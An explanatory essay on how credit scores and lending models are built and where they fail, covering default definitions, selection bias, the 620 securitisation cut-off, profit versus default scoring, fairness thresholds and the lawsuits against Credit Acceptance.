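Three private companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep records of most consumer loans in the US. A credit score summarizes a person's records as a number, typically between 300 and 850, used to rank people by their risk of default. The score affects how much a person can borrow and at what interest rate. The best-known is the FICO score, which the Fair Isaac Corporation launched in 1989.

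Credit score formulas are secret. *Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024) says the usual target label is whether someone will fall at least 90 days behind on any debt within the next two years. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) describes FICO's bad events more loosely, as anything from one missed payment to bankruptcy. The score companies say that payment history accounts for about 35% of the variation in scores, amounts owed for 30%, length of credit history for 15%, and new credit and the mix of loan types for 10% each. Scores leave out income and savings, and the law bars the companies from using race, sex, age or address.

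Changing either the lateness or the time window changes who counts as a bad risk. Take three invented borrowers:

| What the borrower does | 30 days late within 1 year | 90 days late within 2 years | 90 days late within 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets a bill in month 4 and pays it 40 days late | Bad | Good | Good |
| Loses a job, is 95 days behind by month 18, then catches up | Good | Bad | Bad |
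| Pays on time until the interest rate jumps in month 30, then loses the house | Good | Good | Bad |

The definition in the first column picks out only the borrower who cost the lender almost nothing. The standard two-year definition misses the borrower who probably cost the lender the most. A model could predict either label accurately and still be of little use to a mortgage lender. Rajan and colleagues cite research in which FICO scores became about a quarter less able to predict mortgage defaults when the window moved to three to five years. Many mortgages last far longer than that.

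The length of the window also has a large effect in real data. In Albanesi and Vamossy's sample, 7.8% of people were at least 90 days behind on payments at a given time, but 18.4% were that far behind at some point in a two-year window.

A definition of default that counts any debt includes people who stop paying a store card but never miss a mortgage payment. *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) looks only at the mortgage. It counts a mortgage as a default if, in the first 24 months, the borrower falls 90 days behind or the loan ends in a write-off, bankruptcy or foreclosure. None of these definitions measures the lender's profit or whether the borrower could afford the payments.

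### People who never got the loan

Lenders see repayment only from the people they accept, so a model trained on their records can be badly wrong. Suppose a lender interviews 100 self-employed applicants with the same score and turns down 50. Of the 50 it accepts, 3 default, while 17 of those it turned down would have defaulted.

The lender's records show a default rate of 6%, so a model trained on them will predict a 6% risk for self-employed people with that score. But that figure is right only for people who passed the interview. If the lender stops interviewing applicants because it has the model, 20 of the next 100 such borrowers will default.

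A model can also make the opposite mistake and reject creditworthy applicants. If lenders have always refused a certain kind of applicant, their records contain no evidence that any of those applicants would have repaid, so the records give a model trained on them no basis for correcting the refusals.

Credit records provide some repayment data on people a lender refuses, because those people often have debts elsewhere. *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, 2022), a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia study, assumes that people would repay a new loan as they repay their existing ones. But a new loan adds to what a person owes and could push them into default. The assumption also doesn't help with people who have little or no credit history. Albanesi and Vamossy cite an official estimate that 11% of American consumers have no credit score, and that these people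 are disproportionately young, poor or from minorities.

### Loans on either side of 620

From the late 1990s, subprime lenders, who lend to people with recent credit problems, increasingly sold their mortgages instead of keeping them. The buyers pooled thousands of loans and sold investors claims on the borrowers' payments, a process called securitisation. The share of subprime mortgages that were securitised rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. Investors could typically return a loan only if it defaulted within three months, so the lender lost little if the borrower defaulted later.

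In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007) looked for evidence that selling loans to investors made lenders careless. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy many US mortgages, had warned against lending to people with scores below 620. Keys and colleagues argue that private investors then adopted 620 as a rule of thumb. If so, a loan to someone with a score of 621 was easier to sell than one to someone with 619, although the two borrowers were almost equally risky.

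The study used data on more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006 and focused on "low-documentation" loans, for which borrowers gave no proof of income and the lender's own judgement mattered most. Investors held more than twice as many of these loans with credit scores just above 620 as just below. The loans just above 620 should have been very slightly safer, but they defaulted more often. Their default rate within two years was roughly half a percentage point to one point higher, a difference of 10–25% relative to the 5% average.

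For borrowers who had documented their income, the cut-off was 600, and defaults on either side of it did not differ significantly. This fits the theory, because lenders had less left to learn about these borrowers.

In *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, Bubb and Kaufman argue that lenders examined applicants below 620 more carefully because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had directly told them to, not because they expected to keep the loans. They think the rule then spread through the software lenders used. The main data that Keys and colleagues used contain only loans that lenders had sold, so those data can't show that a loan at 621 was more likely to be sold than one at 619. Bubb and Kaufman used records that include unsold loans. They also found a jump in defaults at 620, but no jump in the share of loans sold.

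Keys and colleagues replied that this analysis mixed two separate markets, one supplying Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and the other private investors, and that only private investors used the 620 rule. Bubb and Kaufman answered that at least 18% of the loans in their main sample had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They also found a jump in defaults, again without a jump in sales, among mortgages too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy.

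The two sides also disagree about the effects of laws against predatory lending in Georgia and New Jersey. Keys and colleagues found that the difference in defaults shrank while the laws were making loans harder to sell. Bubb and Kaufman found that the laws didn't change the share of loans sold, and pointed out that the laws restricted risky lending directly.

Bubb and Kaufman's argument is more convincing, because the original interpretation depends on a jump in loan sales that they looked for and didn't find. Both sides agree that lenders checked applicants just below 620 more carefully, and those checks evidently excluded some risky borrowers whom the score had missed. But the jump in defaults is weak evidence that selling loans made lenders careless.

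### Lenders stop asking questions

Rajan and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 620 study, tested the idea another way, by following subprime lending over ten years. They distinguish hard information, which a lender can record and prove to a buyer of the loan, from soft information, which it can't. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios (the size of the loan as a percentage of the home's value) are hard information. *Subprime mortgage crisis*, a University of Michigan article about the research, gives examples of soft information, such as how secure the borrower's job is and whether they have large expenses coming up.

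Soft information costs money to collect. Suppose that 10% of applicants with a certain score are bad risks, that each of them costs the owner of the loan $20,000, and that a $500 interview would identify them. A lender that keeps all its loans saves an average of $2,000 per interview, so interviewing is clearly worthwhile. If it instead sells a share s of its loans, at a price that depends only on hard information, the average saving is

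(1 − s) × 0.10 × $20,000

When the lender sells 30% of its loans, an interview saves it $1,400. When it sells 85%, an interview saves it only $300, which is less than the interview costs. (This simplifies Rajan and colleagues' model and ignores any profit from the sale.) The investors in their model expect lenders to skip interviews, so they pay less for every loan with that score. A lender that held interviews couldn't prove what it had learned, so it would get the same low price and still have no reason to interview.

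Interest rates came to depend more on the information in loan files, as would be expected if lenders were collecting less soft information. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in subprime interest rates in 1997 and 50% by 2006. The range of rates that people with the same score paid also narrowed, especially among those with low scores, about whom lenders had the most to learn.

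Rajan and colleagues then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict defaults on later loans. The model used the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate and a few other recorded facts.

| Year of loan | Predicted to default within two years | Actually defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% |
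| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% |

Between 2001 and 2004 the average borrower's credit score rose from 611 to 639, which helps explain why the predicted default rate halved, but the actual rate fell only slightly. By 2006, one loan in three defaulted, while the model had predicted about one in 13.

The errors were largest where soft information should matter most: for borrowers with low scores and, from 2003, for low-documentation loans. Rajan and colleagues fitted a model to low-documentation loans from the late 1990s and tested it on loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitisation took off. The average error in that test was close to zero.

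### Goodhart's law without any cheating by borrowers

Rajan and colleagues checked whether borrowers had inflated their credit scores, which is how people usually expect a score to fail. A borrower who had temporarily inflated a score to get a mortgage should have seen it drop soon afterwards. Such drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, but the model's errors were worst for those with low scores. Low-documentation borrowers were also no more likely than others to see a drop.

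In this account, the lenders changed. A score of 620 described a person's past borrowing the same way in 2006 as in 1998, but borrowers with that score in 1998 had often also satisfied a loan officer, and by 2006 many had not. The link between score and default had depended on unrecorded work by lenders, who did less of it once loan buyers paid them only for what was on record. In the interview example, the same change raises the default rate from 6% to 20% even though the applicants are the same.

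*The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), the published version of the paper, makes the stronger claim that lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the reported facts even when unreported facts suggested a worse borrower. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. Publishers on Facebook did much the same when they produced what its ranking formula rewarded. Economists call the general problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that a statistical relationship measured under one set of incentives may not hold when those incentives change.

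The people using such models were slow to adjust. The rating agency Standard & Poor's waited until November 2007 to raise its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%. In each pool of mortgages, some investors agree to absorb the first losses, which protects those who hold the safest securities. In pools from 2005 and 2006 with many low-documentation loans, Rajan and colleagues found no sign that this protection was greater where their model's errors were larger.

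### How much of the failure this explains

The obvious rival explanation is that house prices fell. For loans made in 2006, the original model's average error was 25.5 percentage points. Refitting the model each year on all earlier loans cut the error to 15.1 points. Rajan and colleagues then added the actual change in house prices in the borrower's state over the following two years, which no forecaster could have known, and the error fell to 6.1 points.

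Falling prices therefore explain much of the disaster in the last year, but they don't explain the errors on loans from 2001 to 2004, because prices were still rising when those loans defaulted. The remaining 6.1 points don't measure how much lenders contributed, because by 2006 a refitted model had already learned from several years of loans made with little screening. Refitting thus removed part of the effect that Rajan and colleagues were trying to measure.

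Kiefer and Mayock studied mortgages made between 2004 and 2016 and found that default models continued to fail on loans from other years even after private securitisation almost disappeared around 2008. Both traditional and machine-learning models failed. Kiefer and Mayock attribute this to changes in the economy. A small deposit, for instance, is much riskier just before house prices fall than just before they rise, so a model fitted in one period can misestimate risk in the next. Training on loans from good and bad years together made the traditional models more stable, but did little for the machine-learning method they tried.

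Elul (2015), in *Securitization and Mortgage Default*, compared loans that private investors had bought with similar loans that they hadn't. The purchased loans did worse overall, but among subprime loans, the purchased ones defaulted less often in the main estimates. The subprime result may be compatible with the findings of Rajan and colleagues, although it seems to contradict them. A lender that doesn't know in advance which loans it will sell has less reason to investigate any of its applicants, so the loans it keeps would get worse too.

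There is good evidence that lenders relied increasingly on hard information and that the old model failed where soft information had mattered. It is harder to say how much of this securitisation caused. Rajan and colleagues had no figures for how many loans each lender sold, so they had to rely on a market-wide trend, and much else was changing in those years. Models can also clearly fail without securitisation. The lenders' behaviour was probably one of several causes, and more important for loans made before 2005 than for those made just before the crash.

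### How well scores sort people

Albanesi and Vamossy tested a widely used credit score on records from 2006 to 2016. They trained a machine-learning model on 79 variables from Experian's files on a million households, to predict the same outcome that score companies predict. For each test, they trained the model on one quarter's records and applied it to records from two years later, so it learned only from outcomes a lender would have known by then.

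The industry sorts people into five bands, from "deep subprime" to "super prime". The score and the model put 41% of people in different bands. Albanesi and Vamossy call these people misclassified, which assumes that the model is right. Any two imperfect rankings will also disagree about people near the edge of a band. But what happened to these people afterwards favours the model. The table covers everyone whom the score called subprime:

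| Band according to the model | Share of the group | Share who defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Deep subprime | 14.7% | 92.5% |
| Subprime | 52.7% | 48.3% |
| Near prime | 22.5% | 17.1% |
| Prime | 10.1% | 8.3% |

A lender that relied on the score's bands would have treated these people alike, though one in ten of them was nearly as safe as the average person in the prime band, where 6% defaulted. Being in the wrong band affects access to credit, since 80% of prime borrowers had a credit card and only 38% of subprime borrowers did. Disagreement was most common in the near-prime band (scores from 601 to 660), where it affected 70% of people, compared with 26% in the super-prime band.

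The score also worked worst for people on low incomes. One measure of a ranking's accuracy is the probability that it places a randomly chosen defaulter below a randomly chosen non-defaulter, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. In the poorest fifth of the sample, this probability was 0.74 for the score and 0.86 for the model, compared with 0.86 and 0.91 in the whole sample.

These figures may make the model look better than it is, because they include people who were already 90 days behind, whom most lenders would refuse anyway. Meursault and colleagues exclude such people and say this is standard practice. But the improvement doesn't depend on including them. Among people in the poorest fifth who were up to date on all their debts, the model still scored 0.81 against 0.76.

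Switching to the model would move people on low incomes up the ranking by about 4.5 places in 100, relative to everyone else. People under 30 would gain about 2 places and people in mostly Black and Hispanic areas about 1. Albanesi and Vamossy think the main reason is that the model depends less on the length of credit history and on recent credit applications, both of which tend to count against the young and the poor.

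The gain for minorities is the least certain of these results. Albanesi and Vamossy had data on race itself for people with mortgages, and in that group Black and Hispanic borrowers lost about 1 place relative to others. Earlier mortgage research by Fuster and colleagues also found that a more flexible model lowered Black and Hispanic borrowers' standing relative to white and Asian borrowers.

This model did well through the financial crisis while Kiefer and Mayock's machine-learning models failed, but the two studies mostly measure different things. If everyone's risk doubles in a recession, a model can still rank people in the right order while predicting half as many defaults as actually occur. Albanesi and Vamossy report that their model's predictions were also close to the actual default rates, but they average these over the whole decade, which could hide large errors in particular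 years. The new model ranks borrowers better but keeps the same target label, so a borrower who loses a house in month 30 still counts as a good risk.

### A lower threshold for poorer areas

More accurate models still work less well in some places than in others. Meursault and colleagues compared areas where the median income is below 80% of the surrounding city's or state's with all other areas. They simulated a lender that gains 1 unit from each repaid loan and loses 4 from each default. Under Lieli and White's rule, this lender should approve anyone with more than an 80% chance of repaying.

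With one threshold for everyone, the lender approved 91% of the people in better-off areas who would repay, but only 85% of such people in poorer areas. Meursault and colleagues lowered the threshold in poorer areas until the lender approved about 91% there too. In their tests on later data, the lender then approved 96 more people who would repay and 18 more who would default, out of every 1,000 people in those areas.

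Meursault and colleagues count the 18 as harmed because a default has financial consequences and makes later borrowing harder. Many more people gain than lose, but a default may hurt one person more than a loan helps another, and the study doesn't measure either effect.

Meursault and colleagues report that equal treatment of good payers reduces their measure of profit by about 0.6%. By their own formula, though, 96 more repaid loans and 18 more defaults should raise profit by 96 − 4 × 18 = 24 units. These results conflict, so the 0.6% is best treated as a rough indication that the cost to the lender is small.

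They suggest introducing separate thresholds at the same time as a better model. On a scale where the highest profit is 1,000, a traditional model with one threshold earned just under 990. A machine-learning model with separate thresholds earned just under 995 and closed the gap between areas. The lender would earn more than before, though less than if it adopted the new model with a single threshold.

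This may be illegal for an American lender. Fair-lending law generally forbids favouring one group of borrowers over another, even a group that lenders have discriminated against in the past, and a threshold based on where people live could stand in for race. Meursault and colleagues point to a possible exception for "special purpose credit programs", which serve people who would probably not get credit under a lender's usual standards. To use it, a lender has to show that the programme is needed, put its rules in writing and say how long it will last.

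## A British high-cost lender that judged staff on short-run results

A lender that seeks profit can predict defaults accurately and still choose the wrong borrowers for that goal. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, studied a British lender that wanted long-run profit but paid its staff to avoid early defaults. The staff made the lending decisions, and their bonus guided them as an objective function guides a model. The researchers compared the staff's choices with those of a machine-learning model trained on profit.

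### The loans and the bonus

The lender makes small, unsecured loans to people with poor credit. Between 2012 and 2014 its average first loan was about £290 for five and a half months, at an annual interest rate of about 660%. Borrowers repay weekly. After a month, those who have kept up can "top up" the loan to its original size, which in effect turns it into a line of credit.

The lender's long-run profit from a borrower depends mostly on what happens after the first loan. Dobbie and colleagues measure this profit as everything a borrower pays the lender minus everything the lender pays out to them, over the first loan and all later ones in the data. It averaged £267 per borrower, even though 35% defaulted on their first loan. Repayment of the first loan explains only about 25% of the variation in long-run profit between borrowers, while the number of loans a person takes out explains 41%.

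Loan examiners interviewed applicants in a branch and decided on the spot whether to lend, but they couldn't change the loan amount or the interest rate. Besides a salary, they earned a bonus that rose with the number of loans they made and fell with the number that defaulted within the first few months. The lender used short-run results because examiners' six-month turnover was 62% and, according to the study's 2018 working paper, measuring their effect on long-run profit would have taken one to two years.

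### Comparing strict and lenient examiners

If examiners hold one group to a higher standard, the members of that group who only just get a loan should be more profitable than the borderline borrowers in other groups. The economist Gary Becker proposed this kind of test in the 1950s. Comparing the average profit from each group can't reliably show whether standards differ, because a group with many excellent applicants will have a high average even if examiners treat everyone alike.

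The lender's way of assigning applicants let researchers identify the borderline cases. Each new applicant went to the next examiner in a rotation, so strict and lenient examiners saw similar people. Immigrants went only to examiners of the same background, and the study compares examiners within those groups. Suppose two examiners each see 100 applicants. The strict one lends to 60 people, who bring in £17,000 over the following years, and the lenient one lends to 70, who bring in £20,300. The ten extra loans went to borderline applicants and earned £3,300, or about £330 each.

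This calculation assumes that the lenient examiner would also have accepted the 60 applicants the strict one accepted, and that examiners affect profit only by approving or rejecting applications. The second assumption is reasonable here, since an examiner met each applicant once and had no influence over the loan terms. The data cover 45,507 first-time applications and 254 examiners. The share of applicants who received a loan differed by 36 percentage points between the strictest and most lenient examiners.

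### Who the bonus kept out

The table gives the estimates for borderline applicants.

| Group | Long-run profit | Default on first loan |
|---|---|---|
| Native-born | £197 | 45.3% |
| Immigrant | £767 | 42.8% |
| Younger | £340 | 49.5% |
| Older | £688 | 35.1% |

Borderline immigrants were almost four times as profitable as borderline native-born applicants, and borderline older applicants twice as profitable as younger ones. By the lender's own standard, examiners were rejecting immigrants and older people they should have accepted. Profits from borderline men and women differed by only £10. Comparing average profits would have hidden most of the problem, since immigrant and native-born applicants differed by just £102 on average.

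None of the differences in default is statistically significant, so Dobbie and colleagues find no bias on the measure that determined the bonus. But the estimates are imprecise. The gap in profit between immigrants and others could plausibly be anywhere from £230 to £910. Borderline older applicants defaulted 14 percentage points less often than younger ones. That would be a considerable bias if real, and the data don't rule it out. The claim that examiners were unbiased on short-run default is therefore more convincing for immigrants than for older applicants.

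### Why a risky group can be a profitable one

Dobbie and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of the examiner's choice. An examiner approves an applicant when

b × β × expected long-run profit ≥ t

where b is the strength of the bonus, t is what approving a loan costs the examiner, and β measures how far long-run profit shows up in the short-run result for the applicant's group. Dividing both sides by b × β gives the profit an applicant must promise:

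expected long-run profit ≥ t / (b × β)

Say t is £10 and b is 0.1. If β is 0.5 for native-born applicants, an examiner accepts those worth at least £200 to the lender. If β is 0.125 for immigrants, the minimum is £800, even though the examiner has nothing against immigrants. If β were the same for everyone, the bonus could still lead examiners to reject too many people, but it wouldn't favour either group.

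The proposed reason for a low β is illiquidity, meaning that a person has little cash to fall back on. Someone with irregular pay is more likely to miss a payment in the first months, and presumably more likely to need another loan later. The bonus penalises the missed payment but doesn't count the later borrowing. Immigrants had predicted profits £38 higher than others with the same predicted risk of default, and older applicants had predicted profits £24 higher. Both groups also had lower credit scores than others on the same income, which fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it. The lender had no records of how people's income and spending changed over time, so Dobbie and colleagues couldn't test the explanation properly.

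Prejudice fits the facts less well. Immigrants mostly met examiners from their own background, and the examiners tended to be older themselves. The bias against immigrants was also about the same in London, where there were many rival lenders, as in smaller cities. Competition should have driven out prejudice, because rivals could profit by lending to the people it excluded. Compared with the machine-learning model, longer-serving examiners were slightly better than newer ones at avoiding default and worse at finding profit, as one would expect if they had learned what their bonus rewarded.

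### Choosing borrowers by predicted profit

Dobbie and colleagues trained one machine-learning model to predict early default and another to predict long-run profit. They started with people who had received loans from the most lenient fifth of examiners, whose outcomes were known. They then worked out what would have happened if the lender had also rejected the applicants each model ranked lowest. They compared this with the results of the next-strictest fifth of examiners, who rejected an extra 8.5% of applicants.

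| How to choose the extra rejections | Change in default rate (percentage points) | Change in profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners' judgement | −2.3 | −£29 |
| Model trained on that outcome | −4.8 | +£38 |
| Same, without nationality, age or gender | −3.9 | +£33 |
| Credit score | −0.5 | +£9 |

The examiners were much better than the credit score at avoiding defaults, though only about half as good as the model. Measured by profit, they did worse than someone rejecting applicants at random. They were evidently skilled at the task their bonus rewarded, but using that skill reduced their employer's profit.

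A profit-based rule would presumably approve more immigrants and older people, because they were more than twice as likely as others to be in the top quarter of predicted profit. Dobbie and colleagues found no sign that the profit model was biased. People with the same predicted profit brought in similar actual profit whatever their nationality, age or gender. The lender could leave those characteristics out of the model, as the law would require, and lose only about £5 per applicant.

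In the simulation, replacing the examiners' decisions altogether raises profit by £55 per applicant, or 21%. This figure is less reliable than those in the table because nobody knows what the rejected applicants would have paid. The calculation assumes that the model predicts their payments perfectly and that examiners learned nothing useful in the interview that was missing from the data. The 2018 working paper estimated a gain of over 30%, so the figure evidently depends a good deal on the method.

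The profit measure also leaves out the cost of running the loans. Borrowers who miss payments probably take more staff time, which would reduce the advantage of lending to them, but Dobbie and colleagues think the gaps are far too large for this to explain. A simulation on old records also can't show how people would respond to a new rule. For example, applicants might learn which answers suggest a long future of borrowing.

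### Default scoring and profit scoring

Any company that builds a lending model faces the same choice. Default scoring ranks applicants by their chance of failing to repay, as an ordinary credit score does, while profit scoring ranks them by how much the lender expects to earn from them. As in Lieli and White's rule, the expected profit on a loan depends on the gain from repayment and the loss from default. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) makes the simple assumption that the lender loses the whole loan when a borrower defaults.

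Suppose Anna and Ben each want to borrow £300, and the lender earns £100 in interest if a loan is repaid but loses the £300 if it isn't. Anna has a 90% chance of repaying and Ben 75%, so the expected profit is 90 − 30 = £60 on Anna's loan and 75 − 75 = £0 on Ben's. An examiner at the British lender would have picked Anna, who ranks first on both default risk and profit from one loan. But Anna will never borrow again, whereas Ben, if he repays, will take out three more loans of the same kind and repay those too. That adds 0.75 × £300 = £225 to Ben's expected profit, which puts him well ahead of Anna.

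The order can change for other reasons, such as a higher interest rate or a default that comes late, after the lender has recovered most of the money. In data on peer-to-peer loans, which individual investors fund through a website, *Improving Investment Suggestions for Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Lending* (2020) finds that some defaulted loans returned more than loans that borrowers repaid in full. It recommends using both kinds of score together, because a profitable loan can still be risky.

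A lender can also keep a model that predicts default and set the approval threshold to increase profit. *Employing Explainable AI to Optimize the Return Target Function* (Gramespacher and Posth, 2021) does this for business loans, assuming that each dollar lent earns about 15 cents if the borrower repays and loses 80 cents if not. The results are for 1,355 loans that weren't used to build the model.

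| Reject if the chance of default is above | Loans accepted | Correct predictions | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,355 | 89.0% | $61 |
| 40% (best for accuracy) | 1,278 | 91.0% | $99 |
| 17% (best for profit) | 1,153 | 86.5% | $110 |

The most profitable threshold made the predictions less accurate than accepting everyone, because it avoided a few expensive defaults by turning away many businesses that would have repaid. Lieli and White's rule gives almost the same threshold, about 16%. Pursuing profit meant stricter lending here, while at the British lender it would have favoured people examiners were rejecting.

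Profit scoring also does not always help groups that lenders have neglected. *Mindsets and Management* (2025) reports interviews with staff at financial technology companies. Staff at two large companies said that a customer's "lifetime value" was a key part of their credit assessment. Interviewees reported that men take larger loans and pay late more often, which can bring in more money. A model trained on lifetime value might therefore favour men, even if women were no more likely to default.

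### Using profit to test for discrimination

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) applied Becker's idea to an American online lender that leaves both approval and pricing to software. Unlike the British examiners, this software sets a different interest rate for each borrower. A lender that judges risk correctly and wants the same return from everyone would charge riskier borrowers just enough extra to make up for their higher defaults. Average profits should then be equal across groups, so there is no need to find the borderline cases. If one group's loans earn more than other groups' loans, the lender has probably charged that group too much for its risk.

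The researchers measured the annual return on 79,251 three-year loans made in 2019. The lender can't legally ask applicants for their race or gender, so the study used probabilities estimated mainly from their names.

| Group | Annual return |
|---|---|
| White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black borrowers | 7.7% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

By this test, the lender charged women too much and Black borrowers too little, relative to how often they defaulted. It aimed for slightly higher returns on riskier loans, but that makes the result more puzzling, because its average target returns for men and Black borrowers were among the highest. Differences in how people shop for loans didn't explain the gaps either.

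The most likely cause is errors in the risk model. The lender withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues built a substitute from the same data. This substitute underestimated defaults by Black borrowers and slightly overestimated defaults by women. The interest rates the lender actually charged show the same pattern. Among people paying the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

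Adding race and gender to the substitute model corrected these errors but barely changed its overall accuracy. The chance that it ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter rose from 0.665 to 0.667, so a company that checked only that figure would have missed the problem. American law forbids the correction, which would also have lowered approvals of Black applicants by about 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points. Making profits equal would therefore have reduced Black borrowers' access to credit, whereas Meursault and colleagues' lower thresholds for poorer areas are meant to widen access.

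The test has some limitations. A lender could refuse Black applicants at random and still pass, as long as it priced the remaining loans correctly. These loans also ran through the pandemic, which may have hit some groups harder in ways that no model built in 2019 could have predicted. The test compares groups only with each other, so a lender that overcharged everybody equally would also pass.

### Whether profitable borrowers are better off

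When Dobbie and colleagues say that examiners were biased against immigrants, they mean that the lender missed out on profit. The immigrants it refused were not necessarily worse off. The study defines long-run profit as a borrower's payments minus what they received, so immigrants on the borderline of approval were attractive to the lender because each would have paid it about £767 more than it gave them.

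Some of them may have found that worthwhile. About a quarter of applicants wanted the money for an emergency, and a loan that prevents an eviction could easily be worth its cost. Repeat borrowers also knew what their first loan had been like. But a top-up could equally pay a bill that the borrower couldn't afford after the last repayment, and the lender's records look the same in both cases.

The bonus may have accidentally protected some borrowers by giving examiners a reason to avoid early defaults, which are one of the few signs in the lender's data that a loan was unaffordable. A model trained on long-run profit would accept more early defaults wherever later borrowing made up for them. That would serve the lender's goal better, but it could work against the affordability checks that Britain's financial regulator requires.

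Dobbie and colleagues don't try to settle this, noting that the effects of high-cost credit on people's welfare are "largely unknown", but their method could help. Under the rotation system, some borderline applicants got loans and others didn't, more or less by chance, so researchers could estimate the loans' effects by later surveying both groups about their bills, debts and health. Trials of microloans have made that kind of comparison.

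## Credit Acceptance and car loans scored by expected collections

The British lender made most of its profit from people who kept borrowing. Credit Acceptance, a Michigan company that finances used cars across the United States, can profit from a single loan even if the borrower defaults and loses the car. Its model forecasts how much the company will collect on each loan, and the company pays the dealer less than that.

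State authorities accused the company of making loans that it knew or should have known people couldn't afford. It settled with 40 states and Washington, DC in September 2026 while denying wrongdoing, so no trial has tested the accusation.

### Changing the price instead of refusing the loan

About four in five of Credit Acceptance's loans in 2025 went to people with a FICO score below 650 or no score, according to its annual report, *Form 10-K*. A dealer sells the car on credit and almost immediately assigns the loan contract to Credit Acceptance, which collects the payments.

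The company's software scores each proposed deal using the customer's credit report and application, the car, and terms such as the deposit. The score corresponds to an expected collection rate, the share of the total debt (including interest) that the company expects to collect. The rate includes money from every source, including the sale of a repossessed car. The company bases the forecast on similar past loans, and staff compare it with actual results every month.

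A formula then sets the payment to the dealer, taking into account the expected cash, when it should arrive and the company's target profit. In simplified form:

expected profit = score × total owed − payment to dealer − costs

Under Lieli and White's rule, a lender with a fixed gain and loss on each loan rejects anyone below the approval threshold. Credit Acceptance can instead reduce its payment to the dealer, which is the amount it puts at risk, until the expected profit is high enough. The dealer can often accept the lower payment because that payment plus the customer's deposit usually still exceeds what the dealer paid for the car.

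Suppose a borrower finances $10,000 and owes 60 monthly payments of $280, or $16,800 in all, at an interest rate of nearly 23%. The company pays the dealer $6,600. Of ten such borrowers, two pay in full, four stop after 22 payments and four stop after 8. (These numbers are hypothetical.)

| | Pays in full | Stops after 22 payments | Stops after 8 payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers out of ten | 2 | 4 | 4 |
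| Monthly payments | $16,800 | $6,160 | $2,240 |
| Sale of the car, after costs | none | $2,200 | $3,000 |
| Later debt collection | none | $900 | $600 |
| Total collected | $16,800 | $9,260 | $5,840 |
| Gain after paying the dealer | $10,200 | $2,660 | −$760 |

The average loan brings in $9,400, which gives a score of 56%. The company gains an average of $2,800 per loan, before overheads and the cost of borrowing. A lender that paid out the full $10,000 would lose $600 per loan on average and presumably refuse all ten people.

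The borrowers who stop after 22 payments have each paid $6,160 on top of any deposit. They have no car and still owe more than $4,000, but the lender has made a profit on them.

The table describes loans that the company buys outright, about a quarter of the total in 2025. For the rest, it gives the dealer an advance and shares later collections. It first takes out its collection costs and a fee of about 20% of collections, then recovers the advance, and passes anything left to the dealer. In the example, ignoring collection costs, the fee would average $1,880 and the dealer would eventually get another $920. The company makes this calculation for batches of 50 or 100 loans, so a dealer whose customers mostly default gets nothing beyond the advance.

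Credit Acceptance (2026) says this sharing aligns the interests of the dealer, the consumer and the company. The report also rejects the idea that the company's success depends on consumers' distress, saying it would make the most profit if they all paid off their loans. The example supports that claim, since a borrower who pays in full is worth nearly four times as much as one who stops after 22 payments. But the company has to decide whether to fund each loan before it knows if the borrower will pay in full, and funding all ten is profitable even though eight borrowers lose their cars.

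Credit Acceptance loses money when its loans perform worse than it forecast. According to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), changes in forecasts for existing loans reduced its pre-tax profit by $136 million in the first half of 2026. The company therefore has a strong incentive to predict defaults accurately, but much less reason to avoid defaults it has already priced in.

### What the authorities alleged in 2023

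On 4 January 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that oversees consumer lending, and New York's attorney general, Letitia James, jointly sued Credit Acceptance. The complaint covered about 1.9 million people who borrowed between November 2015 and April 2021, according to Mother Jones' *New York Teams Up With the Feds to Sue Subprime Auto King* (2023). The company had agreed in 2021 to pay $27.2 million to settle a case brought by Massachusetts.

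The CFPB and New York alleged that Credit Acceptance made loans without regard to whether borrowers could afford them. NASCUS's *Jan. 6* (2023), which reproduces the CFPB's announcement, includes the allegation that the company predicted it wouldn't collect the full amount financed on almost four in ten loans. That amount excludes interest, so the company allegedly expected to collect less than the principal on these loans.

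Creative Collaboration's *N.Y., CFPB sue major subprime lender* (2023), a reposted news story, gives the complaint's exact figures as 39% of loans nationwide and about 25% in New York. It also describes a loan from February 2016 to a borrower whom the complaint calls Ms. B:

| Ms. B's loan, according to the complaint | |
|---|---|
| Trade-in value of her old car | $2,250 |
| Amount financed | $8,292 |
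| Total owed, at 23.99% interest over 51 months | $13,301 |
| Score | 60.1 |
| Expected collections | $7,994 |
| Payment to the dealer | $5,614 |

The forecast was about $300 below the principal, but about $2,400 above what the company had paid. As the complaint put it, the company "does not need to collect the full amount financed to profit."

The score is an average over similar loans, so a low one doesn't mean the company expected Ms. B herself to stop paying at $7,994. If half of those borrowers paid everything and half paid a fifth of what they owed, the average would also be 60%, so the four-in-ten figure doesn't show how many people the company expected to default. The alleged results in New York are more direct evidence of failure. According to Auto Remarketing's *CFPB Archives*, officials said nearly 90% of borrowers there fell behind at some point and more than half failed to repay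 on the agreed terms.

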